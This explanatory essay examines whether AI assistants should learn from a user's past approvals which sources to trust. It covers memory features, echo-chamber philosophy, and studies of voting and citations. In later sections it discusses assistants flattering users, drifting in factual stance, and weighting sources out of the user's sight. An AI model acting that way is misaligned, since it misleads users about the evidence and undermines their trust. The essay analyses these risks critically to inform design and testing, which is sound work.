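# Should AI assistants learn which sources each user trusts from past approvals?

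## What it means for an assistant to learn whom a user trusts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the pages they find and writing a reply with links. Software therefore selects the publishers behind each answer. It could select them the same way for everyone, or it could give each user more from publishers whose reports that user has liked before. It would infer what a user likes from past approvals, which could be a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a click, or an answer the user accepted without complaint.

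Suppose Maria and Tom own old houses in the same cold town, and each asks an assistant whether a heat pump would lower their heating bill. Over the past year, Maria has given a thumbs-up to several answers that cited the national energy agency, while Tom has mostly approved answers that cited a magazine for heating installers. The assistant finds the same two reports for both. The agency ran a field trial and puts the average saving at 300 euros a year. The magazine surveyed installers' customers and reports that bills in old houses rose by 200 euros.

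An assistant that treated the reports alike would tell both users that the evidence conflicts. If it had to give one figure, it might average the two and say 50 euros saved. Source weights are numbers or written notes that make an assistant favour or discount a source. With a weight of 0.8 on the agency and 0.2 on the magazine, Maria's figure is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 200, or 200 euros saved. Tom's weights are reversed, so his figure is 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 200, a loss of 100 euros. Assistants write prose and probably never do this sum, but their prose can favour one source in the same way. Maria reads about a trial that found savings, with a caveat about old houses, while Tom reads a warning that mentions the trial in passing. Neither of them asked for this, and neither can tell from their own answer that the other user got a different one.

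### From question to cited answer

An assistant takes six steps to get from a question to a set of links, and a preference about sources could affect any of them. It first writes a search query, which is seldom the user's exact sentence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, send a narrower query about one drug at one conference. Microsoft describes a simpler process for Copilot Chat, which writes a short query and sends it to Bing.

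What the assistant remembers about a user can already shape this query. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* noted that OpenAI added this ability quietly, in its changelog. In OpenAI's own harmless example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones. But if the assistant searched for "heat pump problems in old houses" for Tom and "heat pump trial savings" for Maria, they would get different pages before anyone had weighed the sources.

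In the next step, retrieval, the assistant searches for documents, ranks them and selects some to base its answer on. OpenAI says only that it ranks by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information". The assistant must then weigh reports that conflict. This step matters most for Maria and Tom, and it is the hardest to see because it happens inside the language model as the model composes its reply. Microsoft's description of Copilot lists searching, summarizing and citing but not weighing, which happens during the summarizing.

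The assistant then chooses its wording. "The agency found" and "the agency claims" can describe the same trial, but "found" expresses more confidence in the result. Finally, the assistant cites its sources. A link shows the reader which page is supposed to support a sentence, but not how heavily the assistant discounted another page. OpenAI also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

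Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou argued in September 2026 in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that what an assistant has learned about a researcher can bias several of these steps at once. The assistant may search using the researcher's own framing, rank supporting sources higher and synthesize mixed evidence in a way the researcher will find agreeable. They described how such systems could behave and measured nothing, but their argument explains why web search alone doesn't solve the problem, since an assistant can retrieve more pages while still asking an equally narrow question.

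### Declared, learned and guessed trust

The simplest way for a system to learn whom a user trusts is for the user to say so. Tom could tell the assistant to consult the installers' magazine whenever he asks about heating, or add an outlet to a list, as readers do with Google's Preferred Sources. Tom knows that this declared trust exists, and he chose what it applies to.

Learned trust is trust that the system infers from a user's approvals. Maria never said that she trusts the energy agency, but the system inferred it because she liked some answers in which the agency appeared.

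A system can also guess whom a user trusts from traits that have nothing to do with any source. If people who vote as Tom does tend to distrust government bodies, a system that knew or suspected his politics could discount the energy agency when answering him, even though he may never have read anything it published. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, separates data that users provide from data that systems infer about them (Sampson and Bogen, 2025). Learned and guessed trust are both inferred, but learned trust is based on what the user did with an answer that drew on the source, while guessed trust is based on the group the user is presumed to belong to.

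Learning and guessing may be hard to separate in practice. Sampson and Bogen describe user modeling, in which software maps similarities and differences between users and compresses each person's behaviour into a string of numbers. If such a system had only a handful of approvals from Tom, it could fill the gaps with data from people who resemble him, and it would then be guessing whom he trusts. Sampson and Bogen add that it is difficult to determine which characteristics such a model has captured, so a developer who meant to exclude politics might not notice that the model still captured it through a proxy.

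*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, almost all saved without an explicit request. About half contained something psychological, most often a desire, and 112 recorded a belief. Political opinions were rare. The researchers classed 151 entries as holding especially sensitive data under European law, and only about 2% of those concerned politics, or about three entries in the whole collection. These small numbers are rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on personal data. Still, an assistant trying to infer whom users trust from their politics would have had few plain statements in these entries to use and would have had to rely on hints.

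### Where the knowledge sits

A system can store what it has inferred about whom Tom trusts in a memory profile, a summary of the user that software adds to the assistant's input before it answers. The profile might contain the line "prefers the installers' magazine on heating questions". The language model then bases its answer on both that line and the question. The model itself stays the same for every user, and Tom can open the profile and delete the line if the company lets him.

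The other place is a personalized reward model, which predicts how much a particular user will like an answer. Developers fit it to a record of approvals and can then use it in two ways. The assistant can write several drafts for Tom and show him the one the reward model scores highest, or developers can use the scores to train a version of the assistant for him. If Tom has tended to approve answers that lead with the magazine, similar drafts will score well. But his preference for the magazine exists only as a tendency in the scores, mixed up with his taste for short answers or a friendly tone, so there is no explicit record of that trust for him to open and correct.

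Training a model for one person was uncommon when Sampson and Bogen wrote. They reported that developers mostly adapt models to groups of customers or specialist fields, and called adaptation to a single account "conceivable". Staiman and Zhou likewise observe that many systems personalize responses when a request arrives, using saved memories, instructions and past conversations, rather than retraining the model after each chat.

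### What the main assistants do in late 2026

The companies' documentation fits that observation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's documentation for Copilot all describe stored information about the user that the assistant draws on when it answers. None describes a personalized reward model. The memory features differ in what they gather and how they treat sensitive matters.

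| Company and assistant | What carries over between chats | What the user can inspect | Politics and other sensitive matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Details from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | A high-level summary, open to correction, and saved memories | Can appear in memory if the user shares them |
| Google, Gemini | "Personalised insights" from past chats, plus the user's instructions | A summary that the user can edit | Gemini may use sensitive information from chats |
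| Anthropic, Claude | Separate topics that Claude saves during a chat | Every topic, with controls to edit or delete it | Claude does not store them unless the user opts in |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Saved memories, plus activity on Bing, Edge and MSN | A list of memories that the user can delete | Not used to personalize, by design, in the app as it stood before an August 2026 update |

ChatGPT's memory has changed the most. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 feature relied mostly on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later the company added a background process called dreaming, which reviews many conversations and writes its own account of the user. In 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the whole memory system on that process.

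None of the four companies documents learning which sources a user trusts from that user's approvals. Most of what they say about feedback concerns the service as a whole. Microsoft says it reviews feedback to keep Copilot's search safe for everyone. Google disconnects the feedback its staff review from the user's account, so the system can't then use it to learn about that user. However, Google may still use feedback to personalize Gemini, because the activity it saves with an account includes feedback, and it uses that activity for personalization depending on settings and region. It does not mention sources when describing this personalization.

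The nearest documented case was a ChatGPT feature called Pulse, which did research overnight and delivered a set of short summaries in the morning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* lists a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on these summaries among the signals that helped select later ones, and at launch OpenAI promised that such guidance would make Pulse "more personal and useful" over time. Pulse therefore learned from each user's approvals which topics to bring up, but OpenAI did not say that it learned which publishers to believe. The company retired Pulse in mid-2026 and moved daily briefings into scheduled tasks.

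Below some personalized answers, ChatGPT shows a panel labelled "Sources", where users may be able to mark an item as relevant or not relevant. The items are past chats, saved memories, files and emails, so a user who marks one as not relevant is not rating a newspaper or a website, though the label could suggest otherwise.

Assistants can still learn something about whom a user trusts. A memory system that saves preferences automatically could well save "distrusts the energy agency" after a few grumbling messages, and the preferences OpenAI wants ChatGPT to follow include implicit ones that shape what is relevant to a user. Browsing and viewing histories are closer to a record of trust, because they show which outlets and channels a person keeps going back to. Copilot can draw on what a person does on MSN, a news site, and Google lets subscribers in the United States connect their Search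 and YouTube histories to Gemini. The companies' examples are about hobbies, travel and shopping, but no technical barrier limits the data to those topics.

The tests that OpenAI describes would not detect this change either, if it happened. The company judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows stated preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. An assistant could do well on all three while drawing Tom's answers from fewer publishers every month.

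### Two things to find out

For anyone who deliberately builds this feature or has to judge it, the first question is how it affects a user's epistemic diet, the range and quality of the information a person takes in. Tom's weights might gradually exclude every report that a heat pump works, leaving him in a filter bubble, a range of information narrowed by automated selection based on his past behaviour. The weights could equally help him. If the agency tested mostly new houses and the installers know old ones, Tom's approvals have picked out the better source for a house like his.

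A second question about any such system is whether it follows the user's own trust. Tom may have approved those answers because they were short, or because they told him what he already thought. The system may have filled in his weights from strangers with similar habits. He may even have come to rely on the magazine because the assistant kept showing it to him. This question is separate from the first, whether learning source trust from approvals narrows or improves the information a user gets. A system could guess an excellent set of publishers that Tom never chose, or faithfully follow his considered trust in a bad set.

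## Deciding what the feature should achieve: accuracy, breadth and epistemic autonomy

A developer building this feature for Tom could aim to give him answers he likes, answers that are true, a wide view of the evidence, or answers that draw on publishers he has good reason to trust. These aims often coincide, but giving Tom answers he likes doesn't guarantee the others. He may like an answer because it is wrong in a way that suits him, so the developer needs to know which aim takes priority when they conflict.

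### The case for following each user's trust

Nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, admits that he could not judge a surgeon's skill himself and relies on medical exams, licensing and university hiring instead. Even a climatologist who personally analyses the data has to trust statisticians, chemists and the people who programmed the software. An assistant that reads the web for Tom must trust some publishers on his behalf, and somebody has to decide which ones.

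If the ranking is the same for everyone, the company makes that judgment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against this uniformity. Developers usually train assistants by pooling many people's choices between answers into one score, which serves an "average user" who may match no real person. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the pooled score produces direct answers for all of them.

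Gârbacea also appeals to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to training assistants, but uses it to motivate the weaker claim that every way of pooling preferences favours some values over others. This seems right for many source rankings. A company that ranks government agencies above trade magazines, for example, has taken a view about what counts as expertise. But the argument has less force against a ranking based on how often each publisher's past claims proved correct, because such a ranking doesn't pool preferences.

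Users can also know things that a company does not. Tom knows that his house has thick stone walls and small radiators, and he may have heard from neighbours that the magazine's figures match their bills. Suppose a heat pump would add 150 euros a year to his bill. The equally weighted figure, a saving of 50 euros, would be wrong by 200, while Tom's figure, a loss of 100, would be wrong by only 50. But if the pump would save him 250 euros, the equally weighted figure would again be wrong by 200, and Tom's by 350. Private knowledge is therefore a reason to use Tom's figure only if he has such knowledge, and the assistant can't tell from his thumbs-up whether he does.

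Personalization works for some purposes. Gârbacea reports that personalized models beat non-personalized ones by 15 to 30% on LaMP, a set of tests with tasks such as writing a headline as a particular author would. This is good evidence that a model can learn someone's habits from their past writing, but weak evidence about source trust. In LaMP the right headline is whatever the author wrote, while the correct answer to a question about Tom's heating bill doesn't depend on what Tom would have written.

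Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues were more guarded in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), written when assistants that learned from each user's feedback were still mostly a prospect. They counted efficiency and autonomy among the benefits for individuals, and over-reliance, profiling and social polarization among the risks. They proposed three tiers: governments set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies add their own restrictions or requirements, and users tailor the model within those limits. In Tom's case, the company could require the assistant to consult at least one independent measurement for every answer about household costs, and Tom could then favour the magazine as much as he likes.

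### The case against

Tom gives an answer about heat pumps a thumbs-up seconds after reading it, but he won't learn what a heat pump does to his bill until about a year after he buys one, and he is unlikely to go back and change his rating then. His approval can show that he found the answer clear or welcome, but it is weak evidence that the answer was right. People also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

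He also can't see what his approval did. Someone who buys a newspaper with a known slant can allow for it. Nguyen, drawing on work by Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, argues that personal filters online are more troubling because they are secret. Many users don't know a filter exists, and most who do can't find out how it works, so they can't compensate for it. A search engine would at least give Tom a list of results, where he might notice that the energy agency is missing, but an assistant gives him a finished paragraph. Gârbacea accepts this concern and warns that personalized language models could produce stronger filter bubbles than current recommender systems, because they analyse and combine information as well as find it.

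One of Gârbacea's replies to critics also counts against the feature. Some critics say that ordinary assistants are good enough because most users are satisfied. She answers that satisfied users have never seen the better service that personalization might give them. But once the assistant applies Tom's weights, he never sees the unweighted answer either, so his satisfaction with the weighted one is no better as evidence.

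Over time, a system that serves Tom's present preferences too well could remove the friction that would have led him to revise them, which Gârbacea calls value lock-in. She does not think uniform assistants are safe either, and cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She proposes satisfying preferences as far as possible within a fixed requirement for diversity. For example, when only two publishers have studied the question, an assistant might never let a competent publisher's weight fall below 0.3. Tom's figure would then be 0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 200, a loss of 50 euros instead of 100. This floor limits how far the assistant can favour one publisher, but a developer still needs another way to find out which publisher deserves more weight.

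### Missing voices and discredited voices

Nguyen distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers, terms that people who worry about personalization often use interchangeably. He uses "epistemic bubble" for a situation in which relevant voices are left out, often by accident, and a filter bubble is the kind that software produces. People in an echo chamber may hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. He defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and outsiders by discrediting outsiders and boosting members' credentials. Members must share certain core beliefs, some of which support that gap.

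A bubble can form even if every source in it is excellent. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about everything new in opera and ballet but could miss that his country was sliding into fascism. A developer who checks only whether each of Tom's publishers is accurate would overlook this problem.

Bubbles also make people too confident, because agreement between sources counts as evidence only if the sources could have disagreed. Suppose Tom thinks a heat pump is equally likely to raise or lower his bill, and three independent publishers, each right 70% of the time, all report that it would raise it. The chance of all three reporting this is 0.7³, or 0.343, if it is true and 0.3³, or 0.027, if it is false, so Tom should now be about 93% confident that his bill would rise. But if the assistant chose those three because they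 always say what Tom likes to hear about heat pumps, they would have reported this in either case, and he should still be at 50%. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement adds little evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached the belief independently.

The remedies also differ. Exposure to the missing information is enough to burst a bubble, but it can make an echo chamber worse, because members may have been told in advance what outsiders will say and why. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this forewarning evidential preemption. If a cult leader tells followers that outsiders will call them a cult, and outsiders then do, the correct prediction gives the followers a reason to trust the leader more.

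Source weights could put Tom in either position, depending on whether they affect which sources the assistant shows him or how it describes them. If they keep the agency's trial out of the search results, Tom is in a bubble, and a sentence about the trial with a link would probably get him out. If the assistant always mentions the trial but writes that the agency "claims" savings and that installers dispute its methods, Tom sees every relevant source but still learns to dismiss one of them. More reports from the agency won't help if the assistant casts the same doubt on each one.

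Nguyen thinks that escaping an echo chamber depends on trust, and gives the example of Derek Black, who grew up as the heir apparent of an American neo-Nazi movement. Black changed his mind after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned his trust. An assistant has fewer ways to earn trust, but it could explain how the agency ran its trial, or find an installer Tom respects who takes the trial seriously.

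An assistant alone may not be able to create an echo chamber in this strict sense, because one person and a piece of software are not a community. Tom is more likely to pick up a blanket distrust of the agency elsewhere. If the assistant then stored a note such as "distrusts the energy agency", that distrust would affect every answer about heating.

Distrust can also be correct. Nguyen points out that someone who opposed the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been right to distrust most people around them, and Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argues that echo chambers, as structures, are neutral. If that is right, nobody can judge Tom's weights by their pattern alone. A weight of 0.2 on the agency is too low only if the agency is reliable about houses like his.

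But the way he got the weights can still be suspect. Nguyen borrows Thomas Kelly's principle that what it is reasonable to believe should not depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Learning from approvals can easily violate this principle. If the first heating report that Tom liked came from the magazine, the assistant would show him more of the magazine, giving him more chances to approve of it. If the agency's trial had come up first, he might have ended the year with Maria's weights.

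### When someone else may do the judging

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that epistemic autonomy does not require Tom to weigh the reports himself. Her argument starts from the trust everyone places in their own senses and reasoning, which they cannot show to be reliable without using them. Other people have the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent to give them no trust at all. Tom can therefore reasonably take a belief from an authority if he judges conscientiously that this is more likely to give him a true belief, or one that survives his own later reflection, than working it out himself. Zagzebski adds that the authority's view should then replace Tom's other reasons on the question, not be added to them. A patient who averages the doctor's dose with his own guess will usually do worse than one who takes the prescribed dose.

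On this account, Tom keeps his autonomy when he defers to the magazine, as long as the judgment is his. If he compared its figures with his neighbours' bills and then added the magazine to a list, the assistant is carrying out his decision. But if the assistant inferred how much to trust the magazine from approvals he gave for other reasons, nobody has made the judgment that Zagzebski requires, because Tom never considered the question. Critics such as Lackey object that people who set their own reasons aside lose the means to notice when an authority is wrong. That seems a good reason for an assistant to keep showing Tom strong contrary evidence, even when he chose the publisher himself.

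In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's earlier convictions from a jury. He argues that people are biased and overestimate their ability to resist bias, so they are unlikely to volunteer for the correction they need. He would allow the interference if the evidence indicates that everyone affected will probably form better beliefs, and if no moral or practical reason counts against it.

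An assistant that included the agency's trial in all of Tom's heating answers without telling him would be paternalistic in this sense, and the developer could defend it with evidence that users like Tom ended up better informed. An assistant that applies a hidden weight learned from his approvals also interferes with his inquiry without consulting him, but it does so to please him, so Ahlstrom-Vij's argument does not support it.

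Emma Bullock has asked defenders of epistemic paternalism why better beliefs are worth imposing. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, this is ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If they matter only for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would entitle anyone to interfere. A judge who excludes evidence is also more accountable than a company, because the judge follows published rules and a lawyer can appeal, while a company could change a hidden ranking for millions of people overnight. A developer can avoid most of this dispute by telling Tom that heating answers always include public trial data and letting him turn that off.

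### What people choose and what they would choose on reflection

Economists call the wants that people show through their behaviour revealed preferences. Reflective preferences are what people would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model the gap between the two in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform aims to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay.

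Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If the next item is tempting enough, the user consumes it regardless of its value to them. Otherwise the reflective side decides, and the user continues only if they expect the content to be worth more than the best other use of their time.

Suppose a user would, on reflection, like to stop after one item, but after each item continues on impulse with probability p. The user then consumes 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is two if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9. The platform records sessions that are on average five times as long in the second case, although the user wanted one item in both.

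Sessions get longer when content becomes more tempting, but also when it improves, and the platform's records look the same in both cases. In the model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, whether more engagement makes users happier depends on which property of the content produced it. Engagement in the model can also climb steadily as the content becomes more tempting, until the user's reflective side decides the platform is no longer worth opening and the user abruptly quits.

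The same problem arises if the platform counts approvals instead of minutes. An assistant could win more approvals from Tom by finding publishers who know more about old houses, or ones who more often tell him that he does not need to spend the money. Tom is in one respect worse off than the users in the model, because they know how their visits tend to go and can stay away, while he cannot avoid a source weight he has never heard of.

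The model assumes that what is good for users is what they would endorse on reflection, which is more plausible for how they spend their time than for what they believe. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in an echo chamber who seeks out new sources and investigates experts before trusting them. The teenager still goes further wrong, because every check relies on beliefs from the chamber. On reflection, this teenager would endorse the chamber's list of sources. A developer should therefore want users to endorse source weights on reflection, but not take that endorsement as proof that the weights are accurate.

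### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies have published principles for how their models should treat a user's beliefs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its assistant's character, accepts that people will depend on AI for information, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. It sets two conditions: the source must be reliable, and people's trust must respond to how reliable it is. Raising the magazine's weight whenever Tom enjoyed an answer would fail the second condition, even if the magazine happened to deserve the higher weight.

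Some of the constitution's other standards apply almost directly. Askell and colleagues consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if the person would be upset to find out. They list selective emphasis among ways to create a false impression, and Tom's answer differs from Maria's mainly in emphasis. They also say that users' instructions change the best response but not the standard for judging it. By that reasoning, Tom's interest in the magazine is a good reason to tell him what it found, but it does not make a thin survey stronger.

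However, the constitution does not favour one ranking for everybody. Askell and colleagues worry that an assistant used by so many people could make their views more alike, and they want Claude to help people see more truly "by their own lights". They also expect it to be sceptical of low-quality websites, so the model keeps some judgment about sources whatever the user prefers.

OpenAI makes a distinction similar to the one between declared and learned trust. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the structure of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. An assistant may adjust defaults such as tone and style in response to hints, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. These "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit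 request keeps the change visible.

If Tom tells ChatGPT to rely on the installers' magazine for heating, he has given an explicit instruction. But if ChatGPT starts to favour the magazine because he liked some earlier answers, and its account of the facts changes as a result, that is the quiet drift the rule is meant to prevent. However, OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and gives memory as an example of a feature outside it. If another part of the product dropped the agency's trial before the model saw it, the model could be objective and still be working from a skewed set of pages.

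OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. A memory note with the same effect might not break this promise, since nobody would have intended that effect.

The Spec keeps changing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which would apply if Tom asked why heat pumps always cost more to run in old houses. The Spec is also partly a target that models do not yet fully meet. In OpenAI's own evaluations, its later GPT-5 models had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s, so a developer should not assume that an assistant will follow a written principle when it uses a user's history.

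### Questions of fact, taste and value

Learning which sources Tom trusts makes good sense when he wants a restaurant recommendation. A critic who shares his taste is useful to him because they agree, and if he approves of the critic's suggestions after eating the meals, those approvals are close to a direct measure of success. But whether a heat pump would lower his energy bill is a question of fact, and Tom's agreement with a publisher doesn't make the publisher right.

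Many questions mix fact with value. If Tom asks whether a heat pump is worth buying, the answer depends on what it would cost him and on how much he cares about emissions, noise or the risk of a large repair. His values should affect which of these facts the assistant puts first, but not its estimate of the cost. Publishers also mix fact with value, so Tom might share the magazine's dislike of subsidies but have no reason to prefer its cost calculations. Giving the magazine a single weight across all his questions would fail to separate trust in its values from trust in its facts.

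Gârbacea proposes a similar division, in which assistants may freely personalize style, tone and level of detail, need safeguards on topics that involve values, and must keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. But she also lists emphasis among the things that mainly affect the user and are suitable for personalization. When two competent reports conflict, the one an assistant emphasizes can determine what the reader believes the facts are, as it does for Tom and Maria. For factual questions, the rule about accuracy should therefore cover the choice of which report to lead with.

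### Four tests for the feature

Accuracy comes first for questions of fact. A developer can compare answers with the weights switched on and off, using questions whose answers are known, and see whether errors fall. The average error is not enough, because it can hide large differences between users. For example, two people might both have Tom's weights, but one's bill would rise by 150 euros and the other's would fall by 250. Their errors with those weights are 50 and 350 euros, which average 200, the same error that equal weights would give each of them. The average would not change, even though the feature helped one of them a great deal and misled the other. This test does not apply to pure questions of taste, which have no outside answer to compare with.

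Breadth means that Tom still sees the strongest evidence against what he expects, from publishers competent to provide it. It does not require balance for its own sake, so an assistant need not include a crank's view in every answer about vaccines. Counting the publishers cited is not enough, because an answer that cites two sources but names the agency only to dismiss it may leave Tom no better informed than an answer that cites one. The test therefore has to cover how the assistant treats each report as well as whether the report appears.

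A developer can measure user awareness by asking users about the feature. Tom should know that his approvals change which publishers the assistant relies on, and he should be able to name the ones it favours on heating and find the setting to change them. If most users don't know these things or can't find the setting, the feature fails, even if the privacy policy meets the legal requirements for disclosure. Gârbacea asks for roughly the controls that this implies. Users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned, and their stated preferences should take precedence over inferred ones.

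The last test is whether Tom would endorse the weighting on reflection, which he can do only if he sees its basis and effect. The assistant could tell him that it has been giving the magazine four times as much weight as the agency on heating because he liked eleven answers that cited the magazine. It could add that with equal weights it would have predicted a saving of 50 euros instead of a loss of 100, and ask whether he wants to keep the setting. If he says yes, his learned trust has become declared trust. If he says he liked those answers only because they were short, the assistant should drop the weights, even if they happened to make his answers more accurate. The developer can still openly recommend the magazine to him based on its record.

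Tom might also endorse weights that fail the accuracy test. That would hardly matter for restaurants. When he asks about his heating bill, the assistant can respect his choice by always telling him what the magazine reports, but that choice should not change the assistant's own estimate of what he would pay.

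## Reading an approval: what it says about a source

Suppose Tom asks whether a heat pump could keep his house warm in January. In a friendly 150-word answer, the assistant advises him to wait. It links to four pages: the installers' magazine, the energy agency, a manufacturer's manual and a forum where owners compare bills. Tom gives the answer a thumbs-up. If the system then raises the weights of all four sources, the agency gets credit for an answer that contradicted its findings. If it raises only the magazine's weight, it assumes that Tom liked the conclusion and noticed that it came from the magazine. But he may have liked the answer because it was short.

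A system can separate these explanations only by comparing many answers in which length, tone, conclusion and source vary independently. If Tom also approved of short answers that relied on the agency and ignored long ones that relied on the magazine, brevity would be the better explanation. But most users give a system little to compare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that only 1 to 3% of users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It proposes learning from mouse movements instead, and a model trained to write text that users would point at earned higher scores from human judges. That is useful for improving answers in general, but a pointer resting on a sentence about the magazine could mean either that Tom believes the sentence or that it puzzles him.

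Clicks on links have a similar problem. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. People used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and they tended to trust the answers they checked less. Their doubt may have come before the check or after it. Either way, a system that counted every click in a source's favour could end up promoting the sources that Tom was suspicious of.

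### What voters reward in answers with links

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected a large public record of people's preferences among answers based on web search. On their website, a user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

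The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to see which features went with winning. The model gives each competitor a score and converts the gap between two scores into a chance of winning. If answer A is ahead of answer B by d, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The researchers let features of the answers, such as length, add to this gap. Each feature adds its coefficient times the difference between the two answers on a normalized scale, so one unit is not the same as one extra word or link.

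The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. An answer one unit ahead on citations and equal on everything else in the model would therefore win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.209)), or about 55%. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which gives 58%. The coefficient for citing Wikipedia was −0.071, which gives 48%, slightly below the 50% that a coefficient of zero would give.

Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, respectively). Links to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

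The researchers call this analysis "purely correlational". An answer with many links may also be more thorough, and voters may have rewarded the thoroughness. But the experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that links have an effect of their own, because it randomly assigned participants to get no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, even when the links were random. Participants trusted random links less than relevant ones, and five links earned no more trust than one.

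If irrelevant links help an answer win approval, a system that learns source weights from approvals can credit a publisher for answers to which it contributed nothing. The system would need to credit only the sources that the answer actually used, and identifying those is harder than reading the list of links.

A vote against an answer that cites Wikipedia can also be misread as distrust of Wikipedia. When Miroyan and colleagues looked at rejected answers that cited it, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. In one case, the user asked about sports news and preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. That user may still trust Wikipedia on the history of the same sport. Perplexity's models also cited more social media and community sites, while OpenAI's cited more mainstream news. A statistical model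 therefore has to separate users' preference for a type of source from their preference for the models that tend to cite it.

Preferences about types of source were also weak compared with the preference for length. The strongest positive one, for technical sites such as Stack Overflow, had a coefficient of 0.073, less than a quarter of the figure for length. A developer would need about 6,000 votes from one person to detect a preference as weak as the one against Wikipedia, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Tom's feelings about the magazine may be much stronger than the average voter's about Wikipedia. If he chose answers that cite it 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons would be enough, as long as he didn't prefer those answers for another reason, for example because they were shorter.

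Three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the votes were not random. Some disagreement is natural, since only the user knows what they wanted from the question.

### Agreement and flattery

Tom may also have approved because the answer matched what he already thought. A common explanation for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction, is that people reward agreement, so a model trained on their approvals learns to flatter them.

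Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the first half of this account on three collections of human choices between answers. They used a language model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was correct. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labels about 92% of the time. In HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic published, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points.

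| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, correct factual claims | Gap, mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors voting on their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is real but small, and the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of the preference also appears in cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Voters also had reason to dislike some disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, rejected answers challenged a correct claim more often than preferred answers did,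 by 4.1 points, about twice the gap for inappropriate agreement.

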